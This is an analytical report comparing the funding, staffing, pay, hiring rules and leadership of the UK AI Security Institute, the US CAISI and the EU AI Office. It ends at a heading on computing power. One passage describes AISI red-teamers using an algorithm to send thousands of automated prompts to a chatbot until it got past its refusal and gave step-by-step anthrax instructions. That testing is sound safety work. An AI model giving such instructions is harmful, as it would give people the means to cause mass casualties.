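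Without knowing what period the €46.5 million covers, nobody can confidently rank the office's budget against CAISI's. If it is one year's budget, the office has more than five times CAISI's appropriation and about two-thirds of AISI's planned £60 million. If it has to last three years, the office has about $18 million a year, not much more than CAISI has with its loan. Transformer compares the €46.5 million with another launch sum, which is weak evidence for the longer period.

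Safety is only part of the AI Office's work, so a budget for the whole office would overstate what it spends on examining frontier models. But the €46.5 million may exclude some or all of the office's staff costs, because the Commission generally pays its officials from a common administrative budget.

The sum also no longer reflects what the office needs, because it predates both the Commission's power to enforce the rules on models and the extra work the Digital Omnibus gave the office. No newer total seems to be public, although the Commission has requested more posts for 2027.

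### Eight times, nine times or six times

Press reports give several ratios between the British and American budgets. Hürriyet Daily News converted AISI's £120 million to $161 million in October 2026, a rate of about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, AISI's £66 million is about $88 million, nearly nine times CAISI's $10 million appropriation. It is just under six times the $15 million that includes the loan, which matches Transformer's "almost six times".

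An Associated Press report carried by ABC News described the center's $10 million as about one-eighth of the British budget. This fits AISI's plan for the current year, which is £60 million (about $80 million). The AP evidently left out the new £120 million, which is reasonable while the timing of that money is unknown.

| British figure | In dollars | Against CAISI's $10m appropriation | Against $15m, with the loan | Against the $20m a year in H.R. 9363 |
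|---|---|---|---|---|
| £60m, plan for 2026/27 | $80m | 8.0 times | 5.4 times | 4.0 times |
| £66m, plan for 2025/26 | $88m | 8.8 times | 5.9 times | 4.4 times |
| £100m, if the new £120m covers three years from April 2027 | $134m | 13.4 times | 8.9 times | 6.7 times |
| £240m, a four-year total mistaken for one year | $322m | 32 times | 21 times | 16 times |

The appropriation is the better American figure for comparing how much each government has committed to its testing body, because a loan is temporary. The loan should be included when comparing what the two bodies can do this year. The last row is a mistake, but an easy one for a journalist to make with "£240 million" in one press release and "$10 million a year" in another.

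AI specialists generally cost more in the United States than in Britain, so a dollar buys CAISI less expertise than the same amount converted to pounds buys AISI. The real gap in what their budgets can buy is therefore probably wider than any of the correct ratios.

### Against the companies' money

All these budgets are tiny compared with those of the companies whose models the bodies test. OpenAI and Anthropic each take in tens of billions of dollars a year. Even a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would take in about $27 million a day, nearly three times what Congress gives CAISI for a year, and would match AISI's planned annual budget in about three days. The companies spend on a similar scale, and computing power is one of their largest expenses.

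According to the October Budget, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the British biosecurity laboratory credits for free use of their models, worth up to £200 million. Before the new money, the government had planned to spend less than that on AISI, its main testing body, over a similar period of three years. The gift may be smaller than £200 million, and the credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value.

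A safety body needs a far smaller budget than a developer because it tests models that are already finished. A developer pays for failed experiments, for training the final model and for the computers that answer millions of users. A safety body needs people to design the tests, enough computing power to run them many times and perhaps a secure place to handle dangerous knowledge. It can reuse some of the tests on the next model, with changes. A budget of $100 million a year could therefore buy a great deal of testing.

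A fairer comparison would use what developers spend on evaluations and safeguards. Companies generally don't publish this in a form comparable to a government budget, and safety work is hard to separate from ordinary product development. For example, making a model harder to trick protects the public and also makes the model easier to sell.

The companies' spending does push up the bodies' costs, because AISI, CAISI and the AI Office hire from the same small group of specialists as the developers and need the same kind of computers. The workload also grows with the industry. Each new model needs testing, and tests of agents that work for hours cost more than tests of chatbots that answer a single question. CAISI has had to meet these rising costs from an appropriation that has stayed at $10 million since fiscal 2024. Britain had planned a similar freeze until this October.

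Governments could also charge developers fees to cover some of the cost, as regulators in some other industries do. For now, AISI and CAISI depend on the money that ministers and Congress decide to give them.

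## Staff numbers, technical expertise and leadership

In July 2026 the EU's AI Office employed 145 people, only 38 of them in the unit that deals with the most capable models. Journalists have used both figures for the size of the EU's AI regulator, so a comparison with Britain or the United States depends on which staff are counted.

Total staff means everyone who works for a body. Technical staff build or run evaluations or do AI research. Frontier-model staff work on the most capable models in any role, including law and policy. A lawyer who drafts an information request to OpenAI counts only as frontier-model staff, and a researcher who works only on robotics counts only as technical staff. None of the three bodies regularly publishes all three counts.

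### AISI: 250 people or 100

According to Transformer, AISI said in August 2025 that it employed around 250 people, including about 90 technical staff. Nearly all 250 count as frontier-model staff because the institute does little other work.

The only newer figure, from May 2026, is much lower. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" at AISI, in an article The Indian Express republished as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The newspaper probably counted only technical staff, in which case AISI had added about ten since the previous summer. If 100 were the total, the institute would have lost 150 people in nine months while its budget hardly changed, and its £60 million a year would come to £600,000 per employee, compared with £240,000 for a staff of 250.

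The total of 250 is more than a year old, and the current number may be somewhat higher or lower. The extra £120 million in the October Budget should let the institute grow, but new staff won't join until it receives the money.

### CAISI: probably well under 80

CAISI has no widely reported headcount. The best evidence is Transformer's statement in July 2026 that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff. CAISI therefore had fewer than 84 people if the comparison used the figure of 250 for AISI, or fewer than 34 if it used the figure of 100.

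The center's budget suggests a staff well below 80. With 80 people, its $15 million for the year, including its loan, would come to less than $190,000 per person, which would have to cover benefits, computing and outside contracts as well as salaries. NIST may lend the center some staff, which would allow a larger team.

Nobody outside the center seems to know how many of its staff are technical. Some presumably work on voluntary standards or on agreements with companies. Even if the center had close to 80 staff in total, it would be smaller than AISI's technical team.

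### The AI Office: 35, 37, 38 or 40

The most detailed figures come from a Commission official who spoke to Soares in July 2026. The official counted 145 staff in six units, with 34 in the regulation and compliance unit and 38 in the AI safety unit, A3. Other reports from the same summer give slightly different numbers:

- In June Commissioner Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.
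- The Croatian news site tportal, drawing on Politico, put the safety unit at 37.
- Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, a Cypriot report, gave 71 people for the compliance and safety units together.
- Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that "only about 35 people work on enforcement".

The first three figures are probably counts of the same people on different days. The 34 compliance staff and 37 safety staff add up to the 71 in the Cypriot report, and one new arrival would bring the safety unit to 38. Virkkunen's "over 40" may include people the other counts left out, such as national experts on loan or staff on short contracts, or the unit may have lost a few people between June and July.

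Touzet's figure of 35 is different because it covers a task. She may have meant the compliance unit, which has 34 people, or the safety unit, which has a few more. Enforcing the rules on frontier models will need both units, because it involves examining the model and building the legal case. Up to 72 people could therefore take part. But the compliance unit also handles the rest of the AI Act, so 72 is too high for frontier models alone, and 35 is probably too low. Even if all 72 only reviewed the replies to August's information requests, which came from more than 30 companies, there would be only about two reviewers per company.

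Virkkunen also said that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so the unit has more than 20 such people. This category is broader than AISI's "technical staff", because it would include a former engineer who now writes policy. The gap between the two bodies' technical teams is therefore probably wider than the figures of 90 and over 20 suggest. The office as a whole also recruited 27 "technology specialists" in two rounds in 2024, but some may work in other units.

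The office is growing more slowly than it planned. Transformer reported that it had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and intended to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160. Seven months after that deadline, it had 145. Pay and recruitment rules explain much of the delay.

| Body | Total staff | Technical staff | Frontier-model staff |
|---|---|---|---|
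| AISI | About 250 (August 2025) | About 90 (August 2025); perhaps 100 (May 2026) | Nearly all |
| CAISI | Fewer than 84, probably far fewer (July 2026; inferred from AISI's total) | Unknown | Most, but some work on standards |
| AI Office | 145 (July 2026) | More than 20 in the safety unit (June 2026), on a looser definition | 38 in the safety unit, plus some of the 34 in compliance (July 2026) |

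### The 38 extra posts

The Commission wants to add 38 people to the AI Office, coincidentally the same number as now work in the safety unit. On 31 July 2026, McNeil (2026) wrote in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, an Associated Press story on Fortune's website, that the EU "is now expanding" the office with 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. But the Commission official who spoke to Soares described the posts as a proposal that depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

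Other evidence supports the official's account. At the end of July the Commission had advertised contract posts in the compliance and safety units and expected about 40 positions to become available during 2027, according to Politis. The people who "will begin monitoring" therefore did not yet work there, and the companies still faced the same 72 officials.

The request may be what remains of a larger plan. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported a plan to hire 53 people for centralised enforcement and a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The Commission may have dropped the other 15 posts or decided to fill them with existing staff.

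The EU has since adopted the budget, though the posts don't appear in public accounts of it. Member states had earlier accepted the Commission's establishment plans, the lists of posts that EU institutions may fill, in Council of the EU's *Draft general budget of the European Union for the financial year 2027* (2026), dated 4 September. This is encouraging but doesn't confirm the AI Office's new posts, because establishment plans normally cover officials and temporary staff, and the office advertised contract posts. The member states also welcomed "stable staffing levels" across the institutions, so the Commission may have to cut jobs elsewhere to make room for some of the new staff.

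The European Parliament gave final approval to the EU's 2027 budget on 25 November 2026, by 406 votes to 184. The 38 posts probably survived, but nobody seems to have confirmed this publicly. The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* doesn't list the AI Office among the areas that gained money, but it covers only what Parliament added to the Commission's proposal, which already included the posts. If they survived and all go to the compliance and safety units, the two units will grow by about half, to around 110 people, during 2027.

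### Where the experts come from

All three bodies have hired people who have worked for AI developers, which is the quickest way to learn how companies build and test their models. They have also hired academics and officials, though the mix differs between bodies.

AISI's best-known recruits are Geoffrey Irving, who left DeepMind to join it, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, who previously worked at OpenAI. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads the institute's red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses in their safeguards. After studying at Harvard, he chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco, according to The Indian Express. Other staff came from universities and the British intelligence agencies. The intelligence recruits are particularly useful because few companies can hire people who know how hostile states operate.

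The American institute's first leaders came mostly from government and universities. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had worked on economic policy at the White House, and its first chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, had led NIST's work on guidelines for managing AI risks (FedScoop, *Raimondo announces picks for U.S. AI Safety Institute's director, CTO*). Two months later the Commerce Department added five more senior people, including Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist; Mark Latonero, a former White House AI official; and Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety (Cooper, 2024, *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders*).

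Christiano is probably the center's most important technical hire. He previously led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the same problem. He was still at the center in July 2026, after more than two years and several directors. Transformer reported that many people consider the center's technical talent among the strongest in Washington. This is hearsay, and the competition in Washington isn't very strong, but it suggests that CAISI's main shortage is in staff numbers.

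The AI Office is harder to judge because the Commission doesn't publish the names of junior officials. The first member of its safety unit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND. Simon Möller, who leads on AI safety, came from Google in Zurich, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from AISI. Wout Schellaert, who had run safety evaluations for OpenAI as an outside contractor in 2023, joined in early 2025 but has already left, tportal reported. At least two members of the office left for AISI in 2025, and each such departure is a serious loss in a unit of fewer than 40.

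The office can also call on outsiders. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, has become its chief scientific adviser. Applications for the post closed in December 2024, but it was still vacant in autumn 2025. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts held its first meeting around the time enforcement began, according to Politis. The panel's members are advisers, so the office will still need its own staff to run an investigation from day to day.

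Staff hired from AI developers may be slow to suspect their former employers, or may hope to return to them. AISI and CAISI can't punish anyone, so their staff have less power to favour a company than the AI Office's staff do, but they can still choose how hard to test. Excluding former developer staff would avoid this problem, but inspectors would know much less about the product.

### Chemical and biological weapons

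The public evidence of expertise is weakest for chemical and biological weapons, although all three bodies are supposed to consider them. The Indian Express describes four AI experts at AISI trying to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. The chatbot refused when they asked directly, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts. Eventually it listed the materials and equipment and gave step-by-step instructions for making anthrax at home.

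Evaluators need skill with language models to get a dangerous biological recipe from one, but judging whether the recipe would work takes a microbiologist, probably one with a security clearance, because a wrong recipe could look just as convincing to anyone else. Evaluators without that expertise may raise a false alarm, or miss a small correction from the model that would make a failed attempt succeed.

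None of the senior recruits named above came straight from a chemical or biological weapons laboratory. This is weak evidence of a gap in expertise, because governments have good reason not to publicise such staff, and some may work in AISI's intelligence team. Each body can also borrow expertise. CAISI can turn to the departments of Defense and Energy, and its agreement with Scale AI suggests that it prefers to share the work of writing chemistry tests.

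The AI Office seems to be in the worst position. Its commissioner singled out cybersecurity when she described the safety unit's skills, and Europe's defence laboratories belong to the member states. The office could appoint outside experts, but it would have to find people with the right security clearances and persuade their governments to share them.

Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab won't necessarily fill the gap at AISI. The government is putting £100 million into the lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Testing whether a chatbot can help someone create such a threat is separate work, though the lab's biologists would be obvious people for AISI to consult.

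### Unfilled posts at the top

An AI safety body without a permanent head cannot make full use of even good staff. The head chooses which risks to test first, negotiates with companies and argues for funding. A temporary head can do all of this, but has less reason to start projects that take years, and companies may prefer to wait and negotiate with the successor.

The AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole office, oversaw the unit during that time, tportal reported, but she also had five other units to run. The safety unit still recruited its first staff and helped prepare the code of practice.

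In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse to head the unit. He is a long-serving official who had worked on telecommunications policy, mobile roaming prices and EU technology funding. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. Critics could fairly ask why the unit waited 18 months for a generalist. But the head of a regulatory unit spends much of their time steering cases through the Commission, and Delescluse is better prepared for that than most AI researchers. He also has Möller for the technical side. His inexperience in AI safety would matter more if his staff also lacked technical expertise.

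According to Transformer, AISI also came under an interim director in September 2025, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. The change attracted little attention, perhaps because Leung and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, provided continuity.

### CAISI's four months with three heads

CAISI's leadership has been much less stable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, as director. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His experience at a frontier developer was one of his main qualifications, but it also seems to have led to his removal. This may discourage researchers at other companies from joining, especially if their employer might fall out with the White House.

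Chris Fall, who had served in the Department of Energy during Trump's first term, replaced Burns the same month. He resigned three months later, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. By August Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had become acting director, according to Financial Express. Raman also runs NIST, the center's parent agency, so he can give the center only part of his attention. In early November the Associated Press reported that the center still had no permanent head and had lost other staff.

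The center stopped publishing assessments in June, while Fall was in charge, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It kept testing frontier models, so the halt affects what the public learns more than what the government knows. The halt doesn't seem to cover the center's partners, since Scale AI released DualChem in October.

The halt in publication still weakens the center. Nobody has to act on its findings, so publication was one of its few ways to put pressure on a company or on other officials. Outside researchers can't check its methods or correct its mistakes without seeing its reports. Scientists also build careers on published work, and the center can't easily make up for that with higher pay. One reason for secrecy is that a report on a model's hacking skills could help hackers, but developers' own staff and AISI face the same problem and still publish results with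 the dangerous details removed.

### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the science director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Information first reported the plan, and CNA summarized it. Six months earlier, around the time Burns joined and left, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. Two former officials described informal reporting lines in November, probably referring to the same change.

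Critics see a loss of independence and fear the White House would use its influence to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that such institutions need nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, sees a wider shift by the administration towards treating model safety as a national security matter, which he believes favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

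Supporters expect the center to gain influence, and its small part in the dispute over Mythos and Fable gives them a good argument. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions. The White House could also benefit from their expertise. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, Trump's senior AI advisers until earlier in 2026, had made their careers in technology investment.

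The move could give the center more influence and less independence, but it had little independence to lose. The White House had already removed one director, and the center's publications had stopped four months before the move became public. That halt is the best evidence for the critics' fears, because an administration that keeps findings secret can ignore or rewrite them without outsiders knowing. If the White House let the center publish again, the move would look much more like a promotion.

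Informal reporting makes either outcome harder to check. Without public terms, outsiders cannot tell who may change a report or whether the three officials still direct the center's testers. In a center of this size, losing three senior people from daily work could also slow the testing that makes their advice useful.

The new supervisors may not favour testing, because Kratsios would rather the center focus on standards. Cairncross had more direct experience of frontier models. He had helped lead the response to Mythos and carried out a June order meant to give the government a better view of models before their release. In November the administration replaced him with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. The center could lose any influence that depended on him,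 and the administration doesn't seem to have announced whether Davies will take over his part in running it.

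## Pay and hiring rules against the industry's

CAISI can normally pay a researcher no more than about $197,000 a year. AISI pays technical staff up to £145,000, or about $194,000, and the AI Office has advertised jobs at up to $120,000. Technical staff at the leading developers can easily earn a million dollars or more. This gap doesn't explain why AISI has recruited so much better than the other two, although officials tend to blame it when the bodies struggle to hire.

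### AISI: a base salary and an allowance

The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an open call for researchers who study how to control AI agents, listed five salary levels for technical staff in August 2026, ranging from £65,000 to £145,000. Each salary combines a base and a "technical allowance", which at the top level are £74,605 and £70,395. Staff can spend both parts as they like, but the institute pays its 28.97 percent pension contribution only on the base. For a researcher at the top level, that comes to about £21,600 a year, roughly half of what it would be if the whole salary counted.

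AISI keeps its researchers outside the British government's standard pay framework for digital, data and technology staff, on the grounds that they need deep expertise in frontier AI safety. This exemption allows the large supplement.

Few recruits start near the top of the pay scale. When AISI advertised for its Model Transparency team in May 2026, it expected to hire at level 4, which pays £85,000 to £95,000 (about $114,000 to $127,000 at $1.34 to the pound), though it might hire exceptional candidates at level 5 (AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*).

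The totals haven't risen since at least April 2025, the date of an AISI advertisement still available on the job board Jobijoba, titled *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*. The base salary at level 4 rose from £42,495 to £47,355 between then and August 2026, but AISI cut the allowance by the same amount. Staff gained about £1,400 a year in pension contributions but no extra pay, while prices kept rising.

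The top job doesn't pay much more. In June 2026 the technology department advertised for a director to run AISI jointly with its chief research officer, at £100,000 to £162,500 (AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*). The department also put AISI's headcount at about 200, more than 100 of them technical, compared with 250 in August 2025. The "roughly 100 employees" reported by the New York Times in May were therefore almost certainly the technical staff.

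### CAISI: a ceiling and short appointments

Most American federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay scale of 15 grades. NIST has its own system, with broader pay bands and pay that depends on performance. In December 2025 it advertised a job for an AI research scientist at CAISI with a salary between $120,579 and $195,200 (NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*). By February 2026 the range for a similar post was $121,785 to $197,200, according to a job board's copy of NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026).

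The upper figure in each case is the salary for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay table for senior political appointees, which caps most federal salaries. NIST can decide where in the range a recruit starts but can't exceed the cap. The same cap applies in San Francisco, where CAISI has one of its two offices and competes directly with developers for staff. Congress has exempted some financial regulators from the normal pay scales.

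Even so, CAISI's pay is good by government standards. The bottom of its range is close to the middle of AISI's level 4, so CAISI seems to pay more than AISI for comparable research work, but AISI has a much larger staff. American living costs may cancel some of CAISI's advantage, but the simplest explanation is that AISI has several times as much money and can pay more people.

CAISI also has some freedom in how it hires. NIST advertised one research post under "direct-hire authority", which the government grants for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. Managers don't have to score and rank applicants, and the usual preference for military veterans doesn't apply. NIST can extend the appointment for up to four years without holding a new competition.

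Short appointments fit the plan Kratsios described to Congress in July 2026, when he said CAISI should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. A researcher who returns to industry after two or three years loses far less money than one who stays for a career. The center gets someone with recent knowledge of how developers work, but it has to replace that person every few years, and its testers may later need jobs at the companies whose models they test.

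The government can also bring in people without putting them on the federal payroll. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researchers and collaborations with non-profits. If another employer keeps paying researchers' salaries, the federal ceiling no longer limits their pay, but who pays them becomes a more delicate question. According to MeriTalk, the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act would widen the government's authority to hire AI experts and require audits of temporary fellows, which suggests that its sponsors see both value and risk in such arrangements.

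### The AI Office: grades and low tax

The AI Office advertised salaries from $55,000 to $120,000 in autumn 2025, Transformer reported. The Commission hires many of its specialists as contract staff and grades them by qualifications and experience, so a better offer from Google doesn't change their grade. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that this leaves little room to attract people from the private sector. Nearly a year later, the Swedish business site Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* still attributed the office's slow recruitment in large part to rigid pay.

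EU salaries are worth more than they look because of how they are taxed. Staff pay an EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax, and Transformer describes their tax obligations as minimal. A British researcher on £90,000 pays about 30 percent in income tax and National Insurance, which leaves about £63,000 ($84,000) before pension contributions. An EU employee on $120,000 would take home the same amount if deductions came to 30 percent, and more if they were lower. The office therefore pays staff at the top of its range about as much as AISI pays a typical research recruit, and those at the bottom much less.

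| Body | Advertised pay for technical staff | What sets the limit | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £65,000–£145,000, about $87,000–$194,000 (August 2026) | AISI's own scale, outside the usual civil service framework | Almost any nationality, for technical roles |
| CAISI | $121,785–$197,200 (February 2026) | Federal pay ceiling | US citizens |
| AI Office | $55,000–$120,000, with low tax (autumn 2025) | EU grades | EU citizens |

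### Salary and shares at the developers

Transformer reported in 2025 that a technical employee of a leading developer could easily get a package of $1 million or more, and that a few packages ran to hundreds of millions. It gave no average, and evaluation specialists may earn less than people who train models. The figures are for total pay, which at these companies normally includes equity as well as salary.

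Equity means shares in the company, or rights to them. It usually vests, or becomes the employee's, in stages, and an employee who leaves early forfeits whatever hasn't vested. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that nothing vests in the first six months at Anthropic. Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, had worked there for four months. "I left before any of my equity vested," he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026).

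Suppose a $1 million package consists of $400,000 in salary and $600,000 in shares. CAISI would have to pay twice its ceiling to match the salary alone, and it has no shares to offer, so it would have to match the rest in cash. A researcher who moved into government would lose salary in every year of public service, but how much they lost in shares would depend on when they left the company. A researcher with years of vested shares may be able to live on any government salary, but one who joined last year would give up most of what the company promised.

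By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list on the stock market, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*. A listing would make it easier for employees to sell their shares, so more of them could afford to take a government job. It could also make those with a lot of unvested stock more reluctant to leave.

AI companies that can pay far more than any government still lose people to each other. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper that introduced the design used in most modern language models, from his start-up Character.AI. Less than two years later he left for OpenAI. Days later, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for AI research on proteins, announced that he was moving from Google DeepMind to Anthropic.

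### Ten researchers for $10 million

If CAISI paid its researchers $1 million a year each, ten of them would use up its $10 million appropriation, leaving nothing for other staff, computers, travel or outside contracts. If it also used this year's share of its loan, it could hire 15.

| Salary per researcher | Researchers on $10m | On $15m, with the loan | On the $20m in H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|---|
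| $1,000,000 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| $400,000 | 25 | 37 | 50 |
| $197,200, the federal ceiling | 50 | 76 | 101 |

These are upper limits, because they leave out benefits and every other cost. AISI couldn't match industry pay either. Paying a million dollars to each of its 100 or so technical staff would cost at least $100 million, and its planned budget for this year is about $80 million.

Paying a few people more is much cheaper. If the special hiring rules in H.R. 9363 let the center pay each of the 15 experts they cover $400,000, their salaries would total $6 million a year, or 30 percent of the bill's $20 million a year. A $400,000 salary would still be well below a top developer's offer, but it might be enough for a researcher who wants to work for the government. The drawback is that the other staff, some of them doing similar work, would earn half as much.

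### Citizenship

Every employee of the AI Office must be an EU citizen. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the European think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of AI talent with European nationality is "very small", and that many of the best move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. The rule excludes the British staff of London-based Google DeepMind. The Commission is also under pressure to balance the 27 nationalities among its staff, which Transformer found slows recruitment further. Baneth doubts that any formal rule requires this balance and sees it as an unspoken political wish.

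The EU's employment rules for contract staff allow exceptions to the citizenship requirement, so the Commission could hire some non-EU citizens without new legislation. However, hiring Americans to inspect American companies might be politically awkward.

CAISI requires US citizenship for its federal jobs, as NIST does for all its employees. This seriously limits its hiring, because American AI companies and universities depend heavily on foreign researchers. A Canadian or Indian scientist who tests models at OpenAI can't take a federal job doing the same work at CAISI, even after working in San Francisco for ten years.

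AISI is much more open to foreign applicants. For technical roles it can hire people of almost all nationalities and sponsor their visas, according to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Other staff, including the director, have to meet the civil service's narrower nationality rules. AISI's freedom to recruit abroad helps explain how it could put an American in charge of its red team.

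### Security clearance and slow procedures

Security clearance further limits who can be recruited, even at AISI. Technical recruits need a basic check, and AISI strongly prefers people who could also pass a counter-terrorism check. That check and the next level up usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest clearance usually requires ten. AISI can therefore hire a researcher directly from California but may have to wait years before letting them see the most sensitive material.

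NIST set a stricter rule for at least one post on CAISI's cyber team, requiring applicants to hold a current clearance for top-secret intelligence when they applied. Hardly anyone who has spent a career at an AI company has one. The requirement makes sense because the center wanted someone who knows how real attackers work, but it limits the search mostly to people from the military, the intelligence agencies and their contractors. A higher salary would help CAISI compete for those people, but it would not make many more people eligible.

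The application procedures are a smaller but irritating obstacle. NIST classified the research post it advertised under direct-hire authority as an IT specialist job. Applicants had to show experience in "customer service", and a university degree didn't count towards the requirements. They also needed a record of peer-reviewed publications, which could exclude good engineers from companies that keep their research secret. NIST read only the first two pages of a résumé and required applicants to certify that they hadn't used a chatbot to answer its questions.

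NIST may also put recruits on probation for a year, after which it dismisses them unless it certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". That is a considerable risk for someone leaving a secure job, particularly at a center where the administration replaced a director within days of choosing him.

Recruitment for the AI Office takes several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. AISI also puts applicants for technical jobs through a series of stages, with one or two skills tests and two to four interviews, including one with the leadership. But Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, attributes the institute's speed to a deliberate decision to free it from much of the usual bureaucracy.

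### Conflicts of interest

Recruits from AI developers may still own shares in them. Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, when he joined Anthropic. If CAISI hired someone in his position, it would probably have to keep them away from OpenAI's models, because federal criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. They could sell the shares or ask for a waiver, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell. CAISI's recruits must disclose their finances within 30 days of starting and every year after that.

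Federal ethics rules also generally keep new employees off matters that involve a former employer for a year, unless the agency authorises an exception. A recruit from Anthropic might therefore have to stay out of tests of Anthropic's models, despite knowing them better than any colleague. A large agency can assign another expert, but in a team as small as CAISI's, the rule could exclude the only one.

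Governments also restrict what staff can do after they leave. A former American official can work for a company but can never represent it before the government on a specific matter they personally handled. Former EU staff must report new jobs to their old institution for two years, and it can forbid a job that conflicts with its interests. In Britain, departments can impose conditions such as a waiting period on civil servants who move to business. Strict rules matter most at the AI Office, since its staff help decide whether a company pays a fine. But they also make a short period in government less attractive, because a researcher who can't go straight back to industry loses more than the difference in salary.

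None of these rules seems to have ended Collin Burns's brief career at CAISI. The Commerce Department could have asked him to sell any shares in his former employers or stay out of certain decisions. The department said it chose Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Press reports summarised in NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* suggested the real reason was his past at Anthropic. If so, no disclosure form could have kept him in the job.

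### Is pay the main obstacle?

The people closest to recruitment say pay is a serious problem. Kratsios said he wanted more money for CAISI mainly because of private-sector pay. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, considers the AI Office's salaries good by the standards of almost any other sector, but told Transformer that "they don't compete" with what AI experts can earn. A gap this large probably affects recruitment.

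Some people still leave industry for AISI despite the lower pay. Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung both left leading developers before they joined, and AISI says its technical staff also include former Anthropic employees. Their previous pay isn't public, but a senior researcher at any of these companies would probably have taken a large pay cut to join. Leung is still at AISI, and in September 2026 the government made her its vice-chair and a security adviser to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

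Josh Engels didn't choose his job for the money either. He left Google DeepMind's safety team in the summer of 2026 and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI because of "how high I think the stakes are right now", as The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) reported. He went to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR does much the same work as CAISI but is free of the federal pay ceiling and hiring rules, so the government faces competition even for people who don't mind earning less.

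The two people known to have moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025 may have wanted more money, since a junior specialist in Brussels could gain from the move. For a senior specialist, the difference after tax would have been small. AISI also lets researchers publish, gives them access to models from several developers before release, and is in a city with a large AI industry. Two people are too few to prove much, but their choice is consistent with the work and its location mattering as well as the salary.

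All these examples are of people who accepted offers. The bodies don't publish how many candidates refuse or why, so nobody can measure how many recruits they have lost because of low pay. A few dozen idealists with vested shares may work for £100,000, but a regulator that needs 200 specialists won't find enough of them.

Low pay probably hurts retention more than recruitment. A researcher can treat two years on a government salary as public service, but ten years could cost them millions. AISI's careers page now lists Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as its former research director, though they may have left for reasons unrelated to pay. The technology department expects the new director to stay for at least three years, but this isn't binding.

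Each body would benefit most from a different change. CAISI already pays as well as AISI, so a higher pay ceiling would achieve little unless Congress also funded more posts and the White House stopped making its senior jobs look insecure. At the AI Office, faster procedures and a few exceptions to the citizenship rule would probably bring in more experts than a modest pay rise. AISI has the fewest barriers to hiring and may not need more applicants for now. In late November 2026, less than a month after the Treasury promised it another £120 million, its careers page listed no technical vacancies, either because it had filled its posts or because it was waiting for the money.

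## Computing power and access to models

Besides staff, a safety body needs computing power and access to the models. A government can build or rent computers, but it can't test an unreleased American model unless the developer supplies it. In September 2026 AISI learned that the developer's consent may not be enough, because the White House can object.

### Running a model and training one

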